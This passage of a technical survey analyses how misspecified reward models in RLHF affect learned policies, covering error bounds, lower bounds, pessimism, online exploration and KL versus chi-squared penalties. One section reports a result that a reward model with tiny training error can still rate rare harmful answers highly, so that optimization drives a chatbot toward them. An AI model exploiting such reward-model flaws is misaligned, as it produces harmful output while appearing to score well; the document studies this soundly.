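For the three responses in the previous section, ε = 0.75 and θ° = −0.5. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, then θ† is close to 1. The feature difference on that pair is 1, so Σ is close to 1 and the distance to be bounded is about 1.5. The predicted differences range from −0.5 to 1, where the smallest slope of σ is 0.197. The bound is therefore 0.75/0.393, or about 1.9, not far above the actual distance.

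In the example with A, B and C, the bound is almost exact. Allowing a shift makes θ° = 0 and ε = 0.05. The weights differ by 1, which is a distance of 0.1 in the norm of Σ because the only compared pair has a feature difference of 0.1. The bound is 0.1002, so the factor 1/2 cannot be improved in general.

When preferences are near-certain, γ is small and 1/(2γ) becomes too pessimistic. The average guarantee from the previous section then gives a better result. It implies that the reward differences under θ† have a root-mean-square error of at most ε/√γ on the compared pairs, and under θ° the error is at most 2ε. By the triangle inequality,

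‖θ† − θ°‖_Σ ≤ (2 + 1/√γ)·ε.

If reward differences reach 5, this is about 14ε, compared with 75ε from the first bound. The first bound is tighter when the differences are below about 2.

### The same step with numerical rewards

Hong and colleagues keep the corresponding term in their analysis of a learner that observes numerical rewards online. They compare the least-squares fit with the best uniform approximation in the class, and they do not assume that this approximation generated the data. Its error appears as an extra cross term in the regression inequality. Over T rounds, the squared differences between the two rewards, summed over the responses tried, come to at most

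16·log(2TN/δ) + 8Tε²,

where N is the number of candidate rewards and ε allows no shift. The mean squared distance therefore has a floor of order ε². There is no factor 1/γ, because the learner sees the reward itself and does not have to infer it from choices.

Their main theorem goes further. It bounds the average gap per round by a quantity of order

(1/β)·(d_E·log(NT/δ)/T + ε²),

where d_E is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new responses can still surprise a learner who has fitted the earlier ones. The floor ε²/β has no coverage or dimension factor, which would be a striking contrast with the result for comparisons. However, the proof appears to lose a factor.

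The algorithm adds a bonus to each estimated reward. The bonus reflects the width, which is the most that candidate rewards can disagree on a response when their summed squared disagreement on past data is at most λ. To allow for misspecification, λ has to be at least of order Tε². The proof then bounds the sum of the squared widths by a constant times d_E, but the definitions give λ·d_E. For example, suppose there is one feature, λ = 100, and the learner tries the same response 100 times. Candidate rewards between 0 and 1 can disagree by 1 every time, so the squared widths sum to 100, while d_E is about 0.7.

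With the factor restored, the floor is of order d_E·ε²/β, up to logarithms. So Hong and colleagues treat the regression step correctly, but their proof does not show that the final bound can avoid a dimension factor. Their method also takes ε as an input, and when ε is unknown, they suggest running the method with a range of guesses and choosing among the results. They leave preference feedback to future work.

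### The corrected bound

Putting the repaired lemma into the argument of Nika and colleagues gives

gap ≤ 2ε + κ·[ε/(2γ) + C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))].

Here κ is the coverage factor, the length of Σ^(−1/2)·(E[φ(x,π*)] − E[φ(x,π̂)]). As n grows, the misspecification floor tends to at most

(2 + κ/(2γ))·ε.

The 2ε term comes from using a linear reward at all, so it would remain even if the learner were told θ°. Learning from choices adds the ε/(2γ) term, where γ converts errors in win probability back into errors in reward. For small γ, 2 + 1/√γ can replace the factor 1/(2γ).

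The coverage factor κ relates error in the weights to error in the policies, as in the standard bounds. Here it depends on the learned policy as well as the optimal one, because plain maximum likelihood doesn't keep π̂ near the data. In the example with A, B and C, κ is 8.5 and the bound's floor is 0.96, while the actual gap is 0.67. With κ = 1 and reward differences of at most 1, the floor is about 4.5ε, a little over twice the floor for a fixed reward.

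Ignoring the constant C and the confidence term, the systematic error exceeds the sampling error once n is above about 4d/ε². For ε = 0.1, this is 400 comparisons per feature. The threshold does not depend on γ or κ because they multiply both errors equally.

The quadratic bound has a corrected version too. The error r̂ − r* is the sum of the error of the best linear reward, whose standard deviation is at most ε under any policy, and a linear function of the features. Inserting both into the integral formula gives

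gap ≤ (1/(2β))·[ε + κ̄·(ε/(2γ) + C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)))]².

Here κ̄ is a coverage factor based on spread. It is the largest ratio of a linear reward's standard deviation, under any Gibbs policy between π* and π̂, to the root-mean-square difference of that reward over the compared pairs. As n grows, the bound approaches a floor of (ε²/(2β))·(1 + κ̄/(2γ))², so the amplification from coverage and curvature is now squared. With β = 1, ε = 0.1, κ̄ = 1 and reward differences of at most 1, the floor is about 0.06. A fixed reward with the same ε has a floor of 0.005, and the corrected linear bound with κ = 1 gives 0.45.

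## Can a better algorithm or fresh data remove the amplification?

With unlimited comparisons, maximum likelihood can lose up to (2 + κ/(2γ))·ε, while the best linear reward loses at most 2ε. The extra loss comes from fitting the reward to one particular set of comparisons. A different estimator can help by using the same data better, and a learner that collects its own data can help by choosing more informative comparisons. But on some problems, no method avoids the extra loss until it has tried a large share of all possible responses.

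### One good response among many

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that in tasks with many successive steps, the number of samples a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if good linear features are available. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) traced this result to a one-step problem inside the construction, a search for a needle in a haystack. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) worked out how the loss in this one-step problem depends on ε and d.

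There is one prompt with K responses, one of which has reward δ while the others have reward 0. Each response has a unit feature vector in d dimensions, where d is much smaller than K. At most d of these vectors can be exactly orthogonal, but far more can be nearly orthogonal. Lattimore and colleagues use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to find K unit vectors whose pairwise inner products have absolute value at most √(8·log K/(d−1)).

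Now let θ be δ times the feature vector of the good response. This linear reward is exactly right on the good response, and on every other response it is wrong by at most δ·√(8·log K/(d−1)). If that error is to equal ε, then

δ = ε·√((d−1)/(8·log K)).

The features therefore allow an accurate linear reward, but the learner can't use them to tell which response is good, because the same construction works for each of the K candidates. Until the learner tries the good response, it sees only zeros (or pure noise). Finding it takes (K+1)/2 tries on average. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that for any learner, there is a problem of this kind on which it loses at least δ·min(n, (K−1)/2) in total over n rounds.

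With a million responses and d = 4,096, δ is about 6.1ε, so an error of ε = 0.1 can hide a response that is better than all the others by 0.61.

This bound is for reward alone. The KL penalty changes the problem, since the optimal policy also has to pay for moving away from π_ref. The following extension is an original calculation. Let π_ref be uniform over the K responses. The best value of the regularized objective is

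J(π*) = β·log(1 + (e^(δ/β) − 1)/K) ≥ δ − β·log K.

Suppose the good response is equally likely to be any of the K, and the learner has sampled n rewards. With probability at least 1 − n/K it has not yet tried the good response. Its policy then cannot depend on which response is good, so the policy gains almost nothing from it, and the KL penalty can only lower its value further. Hence

expected gap ≥ (1 − n/K)·(δ − β·log K) − δ/K.

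The lower bound still holds as long as β is below δ/log K, which is 0.044 in the example. At β = 0.02, a learner with 100,000 samples still has an expected gap of about 0.30, whereas the Gibbs policy of the best linear reward loses at most 0.2. At β = 0.1, a learner that stays at π_ref loses less than 0.0001, because giving the good response much probability would add more KL penalty than reward.

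The argument also applies to comparisons. Annotators who see two bad responses choose at random, so their choice gives no information about where the good response is. Since n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, the bound holds with 2n in place of n.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Lattimore and colleagues also showed that a learner that can choose which responses to try can limit the amplification to a factor of order √d. Their method uses Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem on experimental design. For any set of feature vectors that spans d dimensions, there is a distribution ρ over responses such that every φ satisfies φᵀG⁻¹φ ≤ d, where G is the average of φφᵀ under ρ. This means that no response lies far outside the directions that the data cover. If the bound is relaxed from d to 2d, at most 4d·log log d + 16 different responses are needed. Least squares on their rewards,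 without noise, gives an estimate within ε·(1 + √(2d)) of the truth on every response, including those the learner never tried.

Inserting this error into the quadratic bound for a fixed reward gives a gap of at most ε²·(1 + √(2d))²/(2β), or roughly dε²/β for large d. With d = 4,096, about 35,000 responses suffice instead of a million, but the guarantee on the reward alone is 183ε, which is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. Van Roy and Dong had reached the same qualitative conclusion with a different argument, showing that a sufficiently accurate linear model lets the learner find the rewarding response efficiently.

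The same design works for comparisons on a single prompt, after one change. Only feature differences matter there, so apply the theorem to the vectors (φ, 1), which have d + 1 coordinates. It then says that every φ lies within √d of the mean feature vector, measured in units of the covariance C under ρ. If both responses in each comparison are independent draws from ρ, the matrix Σ is 2C, so any two policies differ by at most √(2d) in the norm that defines κ. The misspecification floor for maximum likelihood becomes at most

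(2 + √(d/2)/γ)·ε.

Without the design, κ can be arbitrarily large. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, annotators compared only A with B, and the learned policy had a gap of 0.67. The responses have features 0, 0.1 and 1, so the optimal design puts half its weight on A and half on C. A and C have the same true reward, so annotators split evenly between them and the fitted weight is zero. The policy therefore stays at π_ref, and its gap is 0.012.

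The design can't be computed for a language model, because that would require listing the features of every possible response. It still suggests that annotators should see unusual responses as well as typical ones, particularly responses whose features could lead the reward model to give them extreme scores.

### A better estimator for a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset can still change how it fits the data. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies regression with numerical labels, rather than comparisons, when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. It assumes that some candidate function is within ε of the truth everywhere, and that no input is more than C times as likely in testing as in training.

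Ordinary least squares can fail here even with unlimited data. Suppose one candidate is wrong by ε everywhere, and a second is exact except on a fraction 1/C of the training data, where it is wrong by √C·ε. Both have a mean squared error of ε² in training, and a tiny adjustment makes least squares select the second. If the test distribution lies entirely in the region where the second candidate is wrong, its mean squared error there is Cε². With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, its error rises from 0.0025 in training to 0.25 in testing, while the first candidate's stays at 0.0025.

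Amortila and colleagues repair this with disagreement-based regression. It compares two candidates f and g only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ, and chooses

f̂ = argmin over f of max over g of the average of 1{|f − g| ≥ τ}·[(f − label)² − (g − label)²].

Outside the bad region, the two candidates in the example differ by only ε, which is less than τ = 3ε, so those inputs drop out of the comparison. The second candidate loses its advantage, and the method rejects it because it does far worse than the first inside the bad region.

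In general, the share of the training distribution on which f̂ is wrong by 4ε or more is at most about 3.6·log(2N/δ)/(nε²), with N candidates and failure probability δ. This share shrinks with n, and the mean squared error in testing is at most

17ε² + O(C·log(N/δ)/n).

The density ratio C now multiplies only the term that more data can remove. Amortila and colleagues can lower the constant from 17 to 10, but with a slower rate, and a variant of the method works without knowing ε. They also show why ε has to be a uniform error and cannot be replaced by the average misspecification ε₂ in such a guarantee. If the best candidate is accurate only on average over the training data, the class may contain only the second candidate, and then the amplification affects every method that returns a member of the class.

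Their theorem also yields a result for preferences, though they do not state one. Treat the outcome of each comparison as a label that is 0 or 1, and let each candidate predict a win probability σ(θ·z). The best uniform approximation predicts these probabilities to within ε/2. Apply the guarantee to pairs drawn from a Gibbs policy between π* and π̂, divide by γ² to turn errors in probability into errors in reward, and use the integral formula for the gap. As n grows, the bound on the gap approaches

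17ε²/(16βγ²),

with no factor for dimension or coverage. When reward differences are at most 1, this is about 27ε²/β. That is lower than the corresponding quadratic bound for maximum likelihood once the coverage factor κ̄ exceeds about 2.5.

This does not contradict the lower bound, because the two results measure coverage differently. In the haystack problem, a policy that always gives the good response is K times as likely to produce it as a uniform reference policy, so the term C·log N/n is small only when n is well above K. By then the learner has seen the good response many times. Feature coverage is a weaker requirement that data can meet without containing the good response. Amortila and colleagues make the same distinction for multi-step problems. If only the features are covered, a loss of order ε times the square root of the coverage factor is unavoidable, but their method avoids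 this loss when density ratios are bounded.

The method has two practical obstacles. First, the filter makes the objective neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues say that the method does not appear to be computationally tractable. Second, C for a pair of independently drawn responses is the square of the ratio for a single response.

### Pessimism needs a wider confidence set

Pessimism, the standard remedy for poor coverage, relies on a confidence set that contains the true weights. Under misspecification there are no true weights, so the set should at least contain θ°. But the usual set is centered at θ̂, which converges to θ†, and its radius shrinks like √(d/n), so with enough data it excludes θ° and every other good approximation.

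Lattimore and colleagues give an example of the resulting failure for LinUCB, a standard optimistic method that values each response at its highest plausible reward. The true weights are (1/2, −1/2). In the first half of the rounds, the learner sees only responses with features (ε, 0) or (0, ε), whose linear rewards are ε/2 and −ε/2. A misspecification of ε can reverse both signs, so that the learner estimates the weights as about (−1/2, 1/2). In the second half, it chooses between a response with features (2, 1), worth 1/2, and one worth 0. It estimates the first at about −1/2 with near certainty, so it never chooses that response and loses 1/2 in each of those rounds, however small ε is.

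Their correction adds ε·Σ|aᵀG⁻¹X_s| to the optimistic value of a response with features a. X_s are the features of past responses, and G here is the sum of X_s·X_sᵀ plus the identity matrix. The added term measures how far errors of size ε on past data could have moved the estimate for a. In the example it is close to 3, which is more than enough to make the learner try the first response.

The pessimistic version for comparisons follows from the repaired lemma, by which θ° lies within ε/(2γ) plus the usual sampling error of θ̂. Take all weights within that distance as the confidence set. Choose the policy that maximizes the lowest value of θ·(E[φ] − v) over the set, minus the KL penalty, where v is the analyst's reference vector. Because the set contains θ°, the lowest value for π̂ is at most its value under θ°. Because π̂ maximizes the lowest value, it does at least as well on this measure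 as π*. The gap is therefore at most 2ε plus twice the radius times the coverage factor of π*, and the floor with unlimited data is

(2 + κ*/γ)·ε,

where κ* is the length of Σ^(−1/2)·(E[φ(x,π*)] − v). Pessimism thus removes the dependence on where the learned policy goes, at the cost of a factor of 2 in the second term. The coverage of π* still amplifies the error.

The example with A, B and C, where annotators compare only A with B, shows how much the extra width matters. With v = 0 and β = 0.1, leaving out the ε term shrinks the set to the single point θ = 1, so the pessimistic policy is the same as the ordinary one and its gap is 0.67. With the full ε term, the set runs from about 0 to 2. The lowest value for C then gives it no advantage over A, so the policy stays at π_ref and the gap is 0.012. If the analyst uses only half of the true ε, the gap is 0.045, which still removes most of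 the loss in this example. The analyst needs some estimate of ε, however, and comparisons of A with B alone cannot provide one because a linear reward fits them perfectly.

### Exploring online with a wrong model

Hong and colleagues apply the optimistic approach to the KL-regularized objective. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives, and the learner samples a response and sees a noisy numerical reward. Under their misspecification condition, one of N candidate rewards, with values between 0 and 1, is within ε of the true reward on every prompt and response. The benchmark is the Gibbs policy of the true reward, so it does not depend on the candidates.

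Their algorithm, MR-KL-UCB, does the following in each round:

1. It fits a candidate reward R̂ to all past data by least squares.
2. For each response, it measures how much candidates that agree on past data can still disagree, and multiplies this uncertainty by a constant m.
3. It adds this product plus ε to R̂ as a bonus, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1.
4. It samples a response from the Gibbs policy of the resulting reward and records the reward it receives.

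Hong and colleagues write β for the multiplier m and 1/η for the KL strength. The ε in the bonus raises all responses to a prompt equally, so apart from the clipping it has no effect on the Gibbs policy. Misspecification instead enters through λ, the largest sum of squared differences on past data at which two candidates still count as agreeing. λ must be at least of order log(NT/δ) + Tε².

The stated floor of ε²/β per round lacks a dimension factor because the proof mistakenly drops a factor of λ. The mistake comes from using two different measures of uncertainty. The main text divides the disagreement on a new response by the square root of the sum of λ and the squared disagreements on past data. The squares of this ratio add up to about the eluder dimension d_E, but optimism then needs a multiplier m of order √λ, while the theorem sets m at order √log(NT/δ). The appendix uses the undivided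 disagreement, for which m = 1 is enough for optimism, but the squares can add up to 2λ·d_E.

Keeping the appendix version with m = 1 and λ of order log(NT/δ) + Tε², the remaining steps of the proof go through and give a total gap of order

(1/β)·(d_E + 1)·(log(NT/δ) + Tε²).

When ε = 0, this is still the fast rate for a correct model. But the floor per round is now of order (d_E + 1)·ε²/β.

No other proof could rescue the stated bound in general, because the haystack problem contradicts it. Set β to half the threshold, that is δ/(2·log K). As long as the number of rounds is small compared with K, the expected gap per round is close to

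δ/2 = (d−1)·ε²/(32β·log²K).

If K grows and d grows faster than log²K, for example like log³K, this exceeds any fixed multiple of ε²/β. The number of rounds can still be large enough to make the log(NT/δ) term negligible. Adding a constant to all rewards keeps them between 0 and 1 and satisfies the theorem's other assumptions. The corrected bound is consistent with the lower bound and exceeds it on this problem by a factor of order log K.

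Hong and colleagues also treat episodes of H steps, such as a conversation in which each reply influences the next prompt. Their second algorithm, MR-KL-LSVI, plans backwards from the last step. At each step it fits the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, where the value is β·log E_ref exp(Q/β) and Q is the estimate it has just made for the following step. It then adds a bonus and forms the Gibbs policy as before. The misspecification condition now says that for each of these regression targets some candidate is within ε everywhere. The stated bound on the total gap is, up to logarithms,

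(1/β)·(H²·d_RL + H³·Tε²),

where d_RL adds up the eluder dimensions of the H steps. The H² arises because errors accumulate along an episode before the bound squares them, and the third factor of H because each step contributes its own ε². The proof repeats the count of widths from the one-step case, so a dimension factor is missing from the misspecification term here as well. It also assumes a finite set that contains every value function the algorithm could produce, and the stated bound leaves out the logarithm of that set's size. Since these functions depend on all past data through the bonus, the logarithm may grow with T unless the bonuses have some simple structure.

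### When ε is unknown

All of these confidence sets take ε as an input. For unknown ε, Hong and colleagues sketch a wrapper that runs one copy of the algorithm for each value on a geometric grid and learns which copy to follow. They take the wrapper from Li and Yang (2024) and their misspecification condition from Foster, Gentile and colleagues, who studied adaptation to an unknown ε in unregularized bandits in 2021. Over a million rounds, Tε² is below 1 for any ε below 0.001, so a grid of eleven values, doubling from 0.001 to about 1, is enough.

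The loss from choosing among the copies is harder to handle, and Hong and colleagues do not bound it. Wrappers of this kind often add a loss of order √T. That would dominate the logarithmic term that makes the KL-regularized rate fast, although the added loss per round would still go to zero, leaving only the floor.

With a single prompt and a fixed list of responses, a learner does not need to know ε. Lattimore and colleagues analyse a method that samples from a near-optimal design, discards the responses that look clearly worse, and repeats with twice as much data. Its total loss in reward over n rounds is of order √(dn·log(nK)) + εn·√d·log n, and knowing ε would only remove the log n factor from the second term. The method does not extend easily to changing prompts, because each prompt has its own list of responses.

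### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Practical online RLHF usually has no bonus. The learner samples pairs of responses from its current policy, asks annotators to compare them, refits the reward and updates the policy. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyses this loop with comparisons as the only feedback and measures the loss from taking the response with the highest fitted reward. If the true reward is in the reward class and every candidate reward scores one response clearly above the rest for nearly every prompt, the total expected loss stays bounded however long the loop runs. With a fixed set of pairs from π_ref, the expected loss falls exponentially in the number of comparisons. In Kang's simulation, with six responses and a correct linear model, the loss per round was close to zero well before round 100.

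This speed can be a disadvantage when the model is wrong, because the learner converges on the wrong response just as fast. In the earlier example, the three responses have true rewards (1, 2, 0) and features (1, −1, 0). If π_ref produces response 2, the best one, 5% of the time and the other two equally often, pairs from π_ref give a limiting weight of 0.38, which makes response 1 appear best. Its true reward is 1 lower than that of response 2, so Kang's measure of loss converges to 1 instead of 0.

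The learner now repeatedly draws unlimited fresh pairs from its current policy, discards pairs of identical responses, and refits on the new pairs alone. The table gives the results for β = 0.1.

| Pairs that annotators compare | Limiting weight θ | Suboptimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| From π_ref | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| From π_ref, then from the current policy until θ settles | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.17 |
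| All three pairs equally often, then from the current policy until θ settles | −2.00 | below 0.001 |

In the first two rows, the policy starts by favouring response 1, so response 2 nearly vanishes from the new pairs. Almost all the informative comparisons are then between responses 1 and 3, which a weight of 1 fits perfectly, so the data give no sign of a problem. In the last two rows, the first fit has the right sign. The new pairs are then mostly between responses 2 and 3, and the weight moves to −2, which is right for the responses the policy produces. This weight is badly wrong about response 1, but the policy almost never produces it. The final gap is smaller than the 0.08 that the best uniform approximation θ° would give.

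## Does the KL penalty limit the damage from a wrong reward?

The coverage factors κ and κ̄ in the earlier bounds can be arbitrarily large, because optimizing a fitted reward may move the policy toward responses that annotators never compared. The KL penalty discourages such moves, and its protection depends on the range of the rewards. Suppose that any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most R in both true and fitted reward.

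### How far the policy can move

The Gibbs policy multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref. With rewards of range R, the ratio of these two factors is at most exp(R/β), so

exp(−R/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R/β).

Wu and colleagues rely on the case R = 1.

A second limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, by which the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). Suppose the fitted reward is within ε of the truth everywhere, after a shift per prompt. The error then has a range of at most 2ε, so its mean under π differs from its mean under π_ref by at most

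2ε·√(KL/2) = ε·√(2·KL).

For a Gibbs policy, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is at most R²/(8β²), so the difference is at most εR/(2β). When β is large, the fitted reward therefore measures the policy's improvement on π_ref almost correctly. Once the KL reaches 2, the inequality is no tighter than the bound of 2ε that holds for any policy.

Pinsker's inequality also limits how much training can lower the true reward. The fitted reward rises by β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, which is at least 4β times the squared total variation distance. The error can reduce this gain by at most 2ε times that distance. Minimizing the difference between these two bounds shows that the true reward falls by at most ε²/(4β). For ε = 0.1, this is 0.0025 at β = 1 and 0.025 at β = 0.1.

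A policy can have a small KL divergence from π_ref and still have a large density ratio. If π_ref produces a response once in a million times, and a policy produces it 1% of the time but is otherwise unchanged, the ratio is 10,000 but the KL divergence is only 0.08. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) has a coverage condition that requires a bounded ratio only for policies within a given KL distance of π_ref. This is weaker than requiring a bounded ratio for every policy, but the constant can still be very large if π_ref has rare responses.

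### A floor that needs only average accuracy

The density ratio leads to a bound on the suboptimality gap that uses the average misspecification ε₂ instead of the uniform ε. Let e = r̂ − r* be the error of the fitted reward, and let Var_t(e) be its variance under the Gibbs policy of r* + t·e. By the earlier integral formula, the gap is at most 1/(2β) times the largest Var_t(e) for t between 0 and 1. The reward r* + t·e lies between r* and r̂, so its range is at most R and its policy is within a factor exp(R/β) of π_ref. The variance is at most the mean squared distance from any constant. Taking the constant to be the mean of e under π_ref gives

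Var_t(e) ≤ exp(R/β)·Var_ref(e).

If both responses in each comparison are independent draws from π_ref, the earlier 1/(4γ) inequality says that Var_ref(e) approaches at most ε₂²/(4γ) with unlimited data. The misspecification floor is therefore at most

exp(R/β)·ε₂²/(8βγ).

If the learner restricts the weights to keep the fitted rewards within range R, ε₂ is the smallest average error that the restricted weights allow. For R = 1, β = 1 and ε₂ = 0.1, the floor is about 0.017. The floor has no separate coverage factor because the comparisons come from π_ref and the penalty keeps the policy near π_ref. The bound does not apply to the earlier example where annotators compared only A with B, because response C was not in the data.

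The first section's example of a rare good response shows what happens as β falls. In that example, ε₂ = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and the learner stays at π_ref.

| β | Largest density ratio | Bound using ε₂ | Bound using ε | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00017 | 0.125 | 0.00007 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.0009 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.0012 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 14 | 1 | 0.12 |

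At β = 1, average accuracy gives a bound several hundred times better than uniform accuracy does, but at β = 0.1 it doesn't help. The actual gap also rises by a factor of about 1,600 over the same range, so the bound's exponential growth is not merely an artifact of the proof. The gap stops growing only because the optimal policy already produces the rare response most of the time.

There is a simple test for when the bound has become vacuous. A learner that ignores the data and stays at π_ref has a gap of at most R²/(8β), by the same integral formula. The ε₂ bound improves on this only if

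β > R/log(γR²/ε₂²).

For R = 1, the threshold is 0.34 when ε₂ = 0.1 and 0.13 when ε₂ = 0.01. A tenfold reduction in average error raises the largest usable value of R/β by only 4.6.

### The penalty sets the size of the step, not its direction

Increasing β shrinks the gap in the table, but it also shrinks what training can achieve. Write s = 1/β. Differentiating the Gibbs policy of r̂ with respect to s shows that the mean true reward changes at the rate Cov_s(r̂, r*), the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. At large β the policy is still close to π_ref, so

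change in true reward ≈ Cov_ref(r̂, r*)/β.

For large β, the best policy raises the true reward by about Var_ref(r*)/β, so the harm and the possible gain shrink at the same rate as β grows. If the learned and true rewards have negative covariance under the reference policy, training lowers the true reward at every large β.

In the three-response example, the true rewards are (1, 2, 0) and the feature values are (1, −1, 0). π_ref is now uniform, so its true reward and its objective are both 1. The fitted weight is near 1 if nearly all comparisons pair responses 1 and 3, and −0.43 if annotators see all three pairs equally often.

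| Fitted weight | β | True reward | Objective J | Best possible J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| −0.43 | 0.1 | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.89 |
| −0.43 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| −0.43 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

With a weight of 1, the covariance is −1/3 and the variance of the true reward is 2/3. At β = 10, the trained policy therefore loses about 0.033 in true reward, while the best policy would gain about 0.067. At β = 100, both the loss and the gain are ten times smaller. At every β in the table, training with a weight of 1 gives a lower objective than leaving the model unchanged. With a weight of −0.43, training helps at every β, and it helps most when the penalty is weak, because the fitted reward correctly ranks response 2 first.

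With a weight of 1, the true reward first falls as the penalty weakens, then rises again. It is lowest near β = 1, where the policy has moved away from response 2 but still often produces the worthless response 3. At β = 0.1 the policy produces almost only response 1, whose true reward happens to equal the reference average. The policy therefore gains no true reward over the reference but still incurs a KL penalty of 0.11.

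The size of the fitted weight matters less than its sign. At large β, the KL divergence is about Var_ref(r̂)/(2β²). Eliminating β from this and the covariance rule gives

change in true reward ≈ ρ·sd_ref(r*)·√(2·KL),

where ρ is the correlation between fitted and true reward under π_ref. In the example ρ is 1/2 for every negative weight and −1/2 for every positive one. For a small given KL divergence, only the correlation determines whether training helps.

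Drawing comparisons from π_ref gives some protection against a fitted reward with the wrong sign. Taking the inner product of the score equation with θ† shows that the fitted reward cannot correlate negatively with a response's win rate against π_ref. At large β, therefore, training does not lower the policy's win rate against π_ref. It can still lower the true reward, because the win rate does not measure how much better one response is than another. Suppose π_ref is uniform over three responses with true rewards 10, 1 and 0 and feature values 0.35, 1 and 0. The fitted weight is positive, but the fitted reward's covariance with the true reward is negative. Training then raises the probability of the second response and lowers that of the first, which is far better.

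### Low training error and high regret

In a LessWrong summary of their 2025 ICML paper, Lukas Fluri and colleagues ask when a low training error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. They define a policy's regret as how far its true reward falls below the best policy's, divided by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below some tolerance leads to a policy with regret below some limit. A single reward model that meets the tolerance but leads to a policy with too much regret makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to find that model.

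Fluri and colleagues first show that, under regularized optimization, a small enough average error in the reward guarantees that training improves the true reward over π_ref, provided that the data give every response positive probability and π_ref is not already optimal for the regularized objective. But the error must be very small. In the unregularized case, the largest safe error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response in the data, and they show that their formula for it is tight up to a factor of √2. A language model assigns minute probabilities to most responses, so no realistic training run would reach such a small error.

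The second result instead fixes the tolerance first. A data distribution is then unsafe whenever it gives too little probability to the responses of some worst policy, and the threshold depends on the penalty. For RLHF with a KL penalty and comparisons drawn from π_ref, a similar theorem shows that the data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that π_ref produces rarely enough. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in countless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some styles will hardly ever appear in the training data. A reward model can give such an answer a high reward with almost no increase in training error.

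Suppose π_ref produces a bad response once in a million times and the fitted reward is the same for all other responses. At β = 0.1, the policy produces the bad response 99% of the time if its fitted reward is 1.84 higher than the rest. At β = 1, the difference would have to be 18.4. About two comparisons in a million would include the bad response, so the average error in the predicted choice probabilities is at most 0.000002.

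But if the fitted rewards have range 1, the policy at β = 0.1 produces this response at most about 2% of the time. The theorem for RLHF therefore depends on reward models that can give ever higher scores to ever rarer responses (see the next section). With R, β and π_ref fixed, the exp(R/β) floor still guarantees a small gap once the average error is small enough. Fluri and colleagues describe their results as weak evidence about current methods, because deep learning often does better than the worst case.

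### A penalty that matches the error

One response to these failures is a penalty that grows faster on rare responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the χ² divergence,

D(π) = ½·E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

Combining the χ² penalty with a KL term makes it possible to train the policy directly on comparisons, but the guarantee comes from the χ² term. Under the combined penalty, the density ratio of the optimal policy is at most of order 1 + R/β, whereas under KL alone it can reach exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these values are about 11 and 22,000.

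The more important property is that the penalty has the same form as the error it must control. Let V be the variance of the reward error under π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π_ref to π changes the mean error by at most

√(2·D(π)·V) ≤ β·D(π) + V/(2β).

Any overestimate of the policy's reward therefore exceeds the penalty β·D(π) by at most V/(2β), which is small when the reward model is accurate on average. The policy that maximizes the penalized fitted reward acts like a pessimistic one, without requiring a confidence set.

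A KL penalty does not have this property. In the earlier example, the policy raises the probability of a response from one in a million to 1%. If the reward model overrates that response by 1, then V is 0.000001 and the mean error changes by 0.01, about 25 times the bound the inequality would give with KL in place of D.

Huang and colleagues assume that the reward class contains the true reward. They show that for any comparison policy π_c, with a suitable β, the learned policy's true reward (without any penalty) is lower than π_c's by at most the order of √(C·log N/n), up to factors that depend on the reward range. Here N is the number of candidate policies and C = E[π_c/π_ref], with responses drawn from π_c. The bound requires coverage only of π_c.

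Their argument extends to a misspecified linear reward. The extension is an original calculation for a pure χ² penalty and unlimited comparisons from π_ref. The inequality above, applied to both the learned policy and π_c, gives a shortfall of at most

√(2·D(π_c)·V) + β·D(π_c) + V/(2β).

Inserting V ≤ ε₂²/(4γ) and the best β turns this into

ε₂·√((C − 1)/γ).

With the χ² penalty, the bound has no exponential in 1/β and requires the reward model to be accurate only on average. If R = 1 and π_c always gives a response that π_ref produces half the time, the shortfall is at most 2.3ε₂. If π_ref produces that response once in 10,000 times, the bound is 225ε₂. The penalty thus protects the learner from rare responses that the reward model overrates, but doesn't help it find rare responses that are good. The best β also depends on V and C, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose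 it from data.

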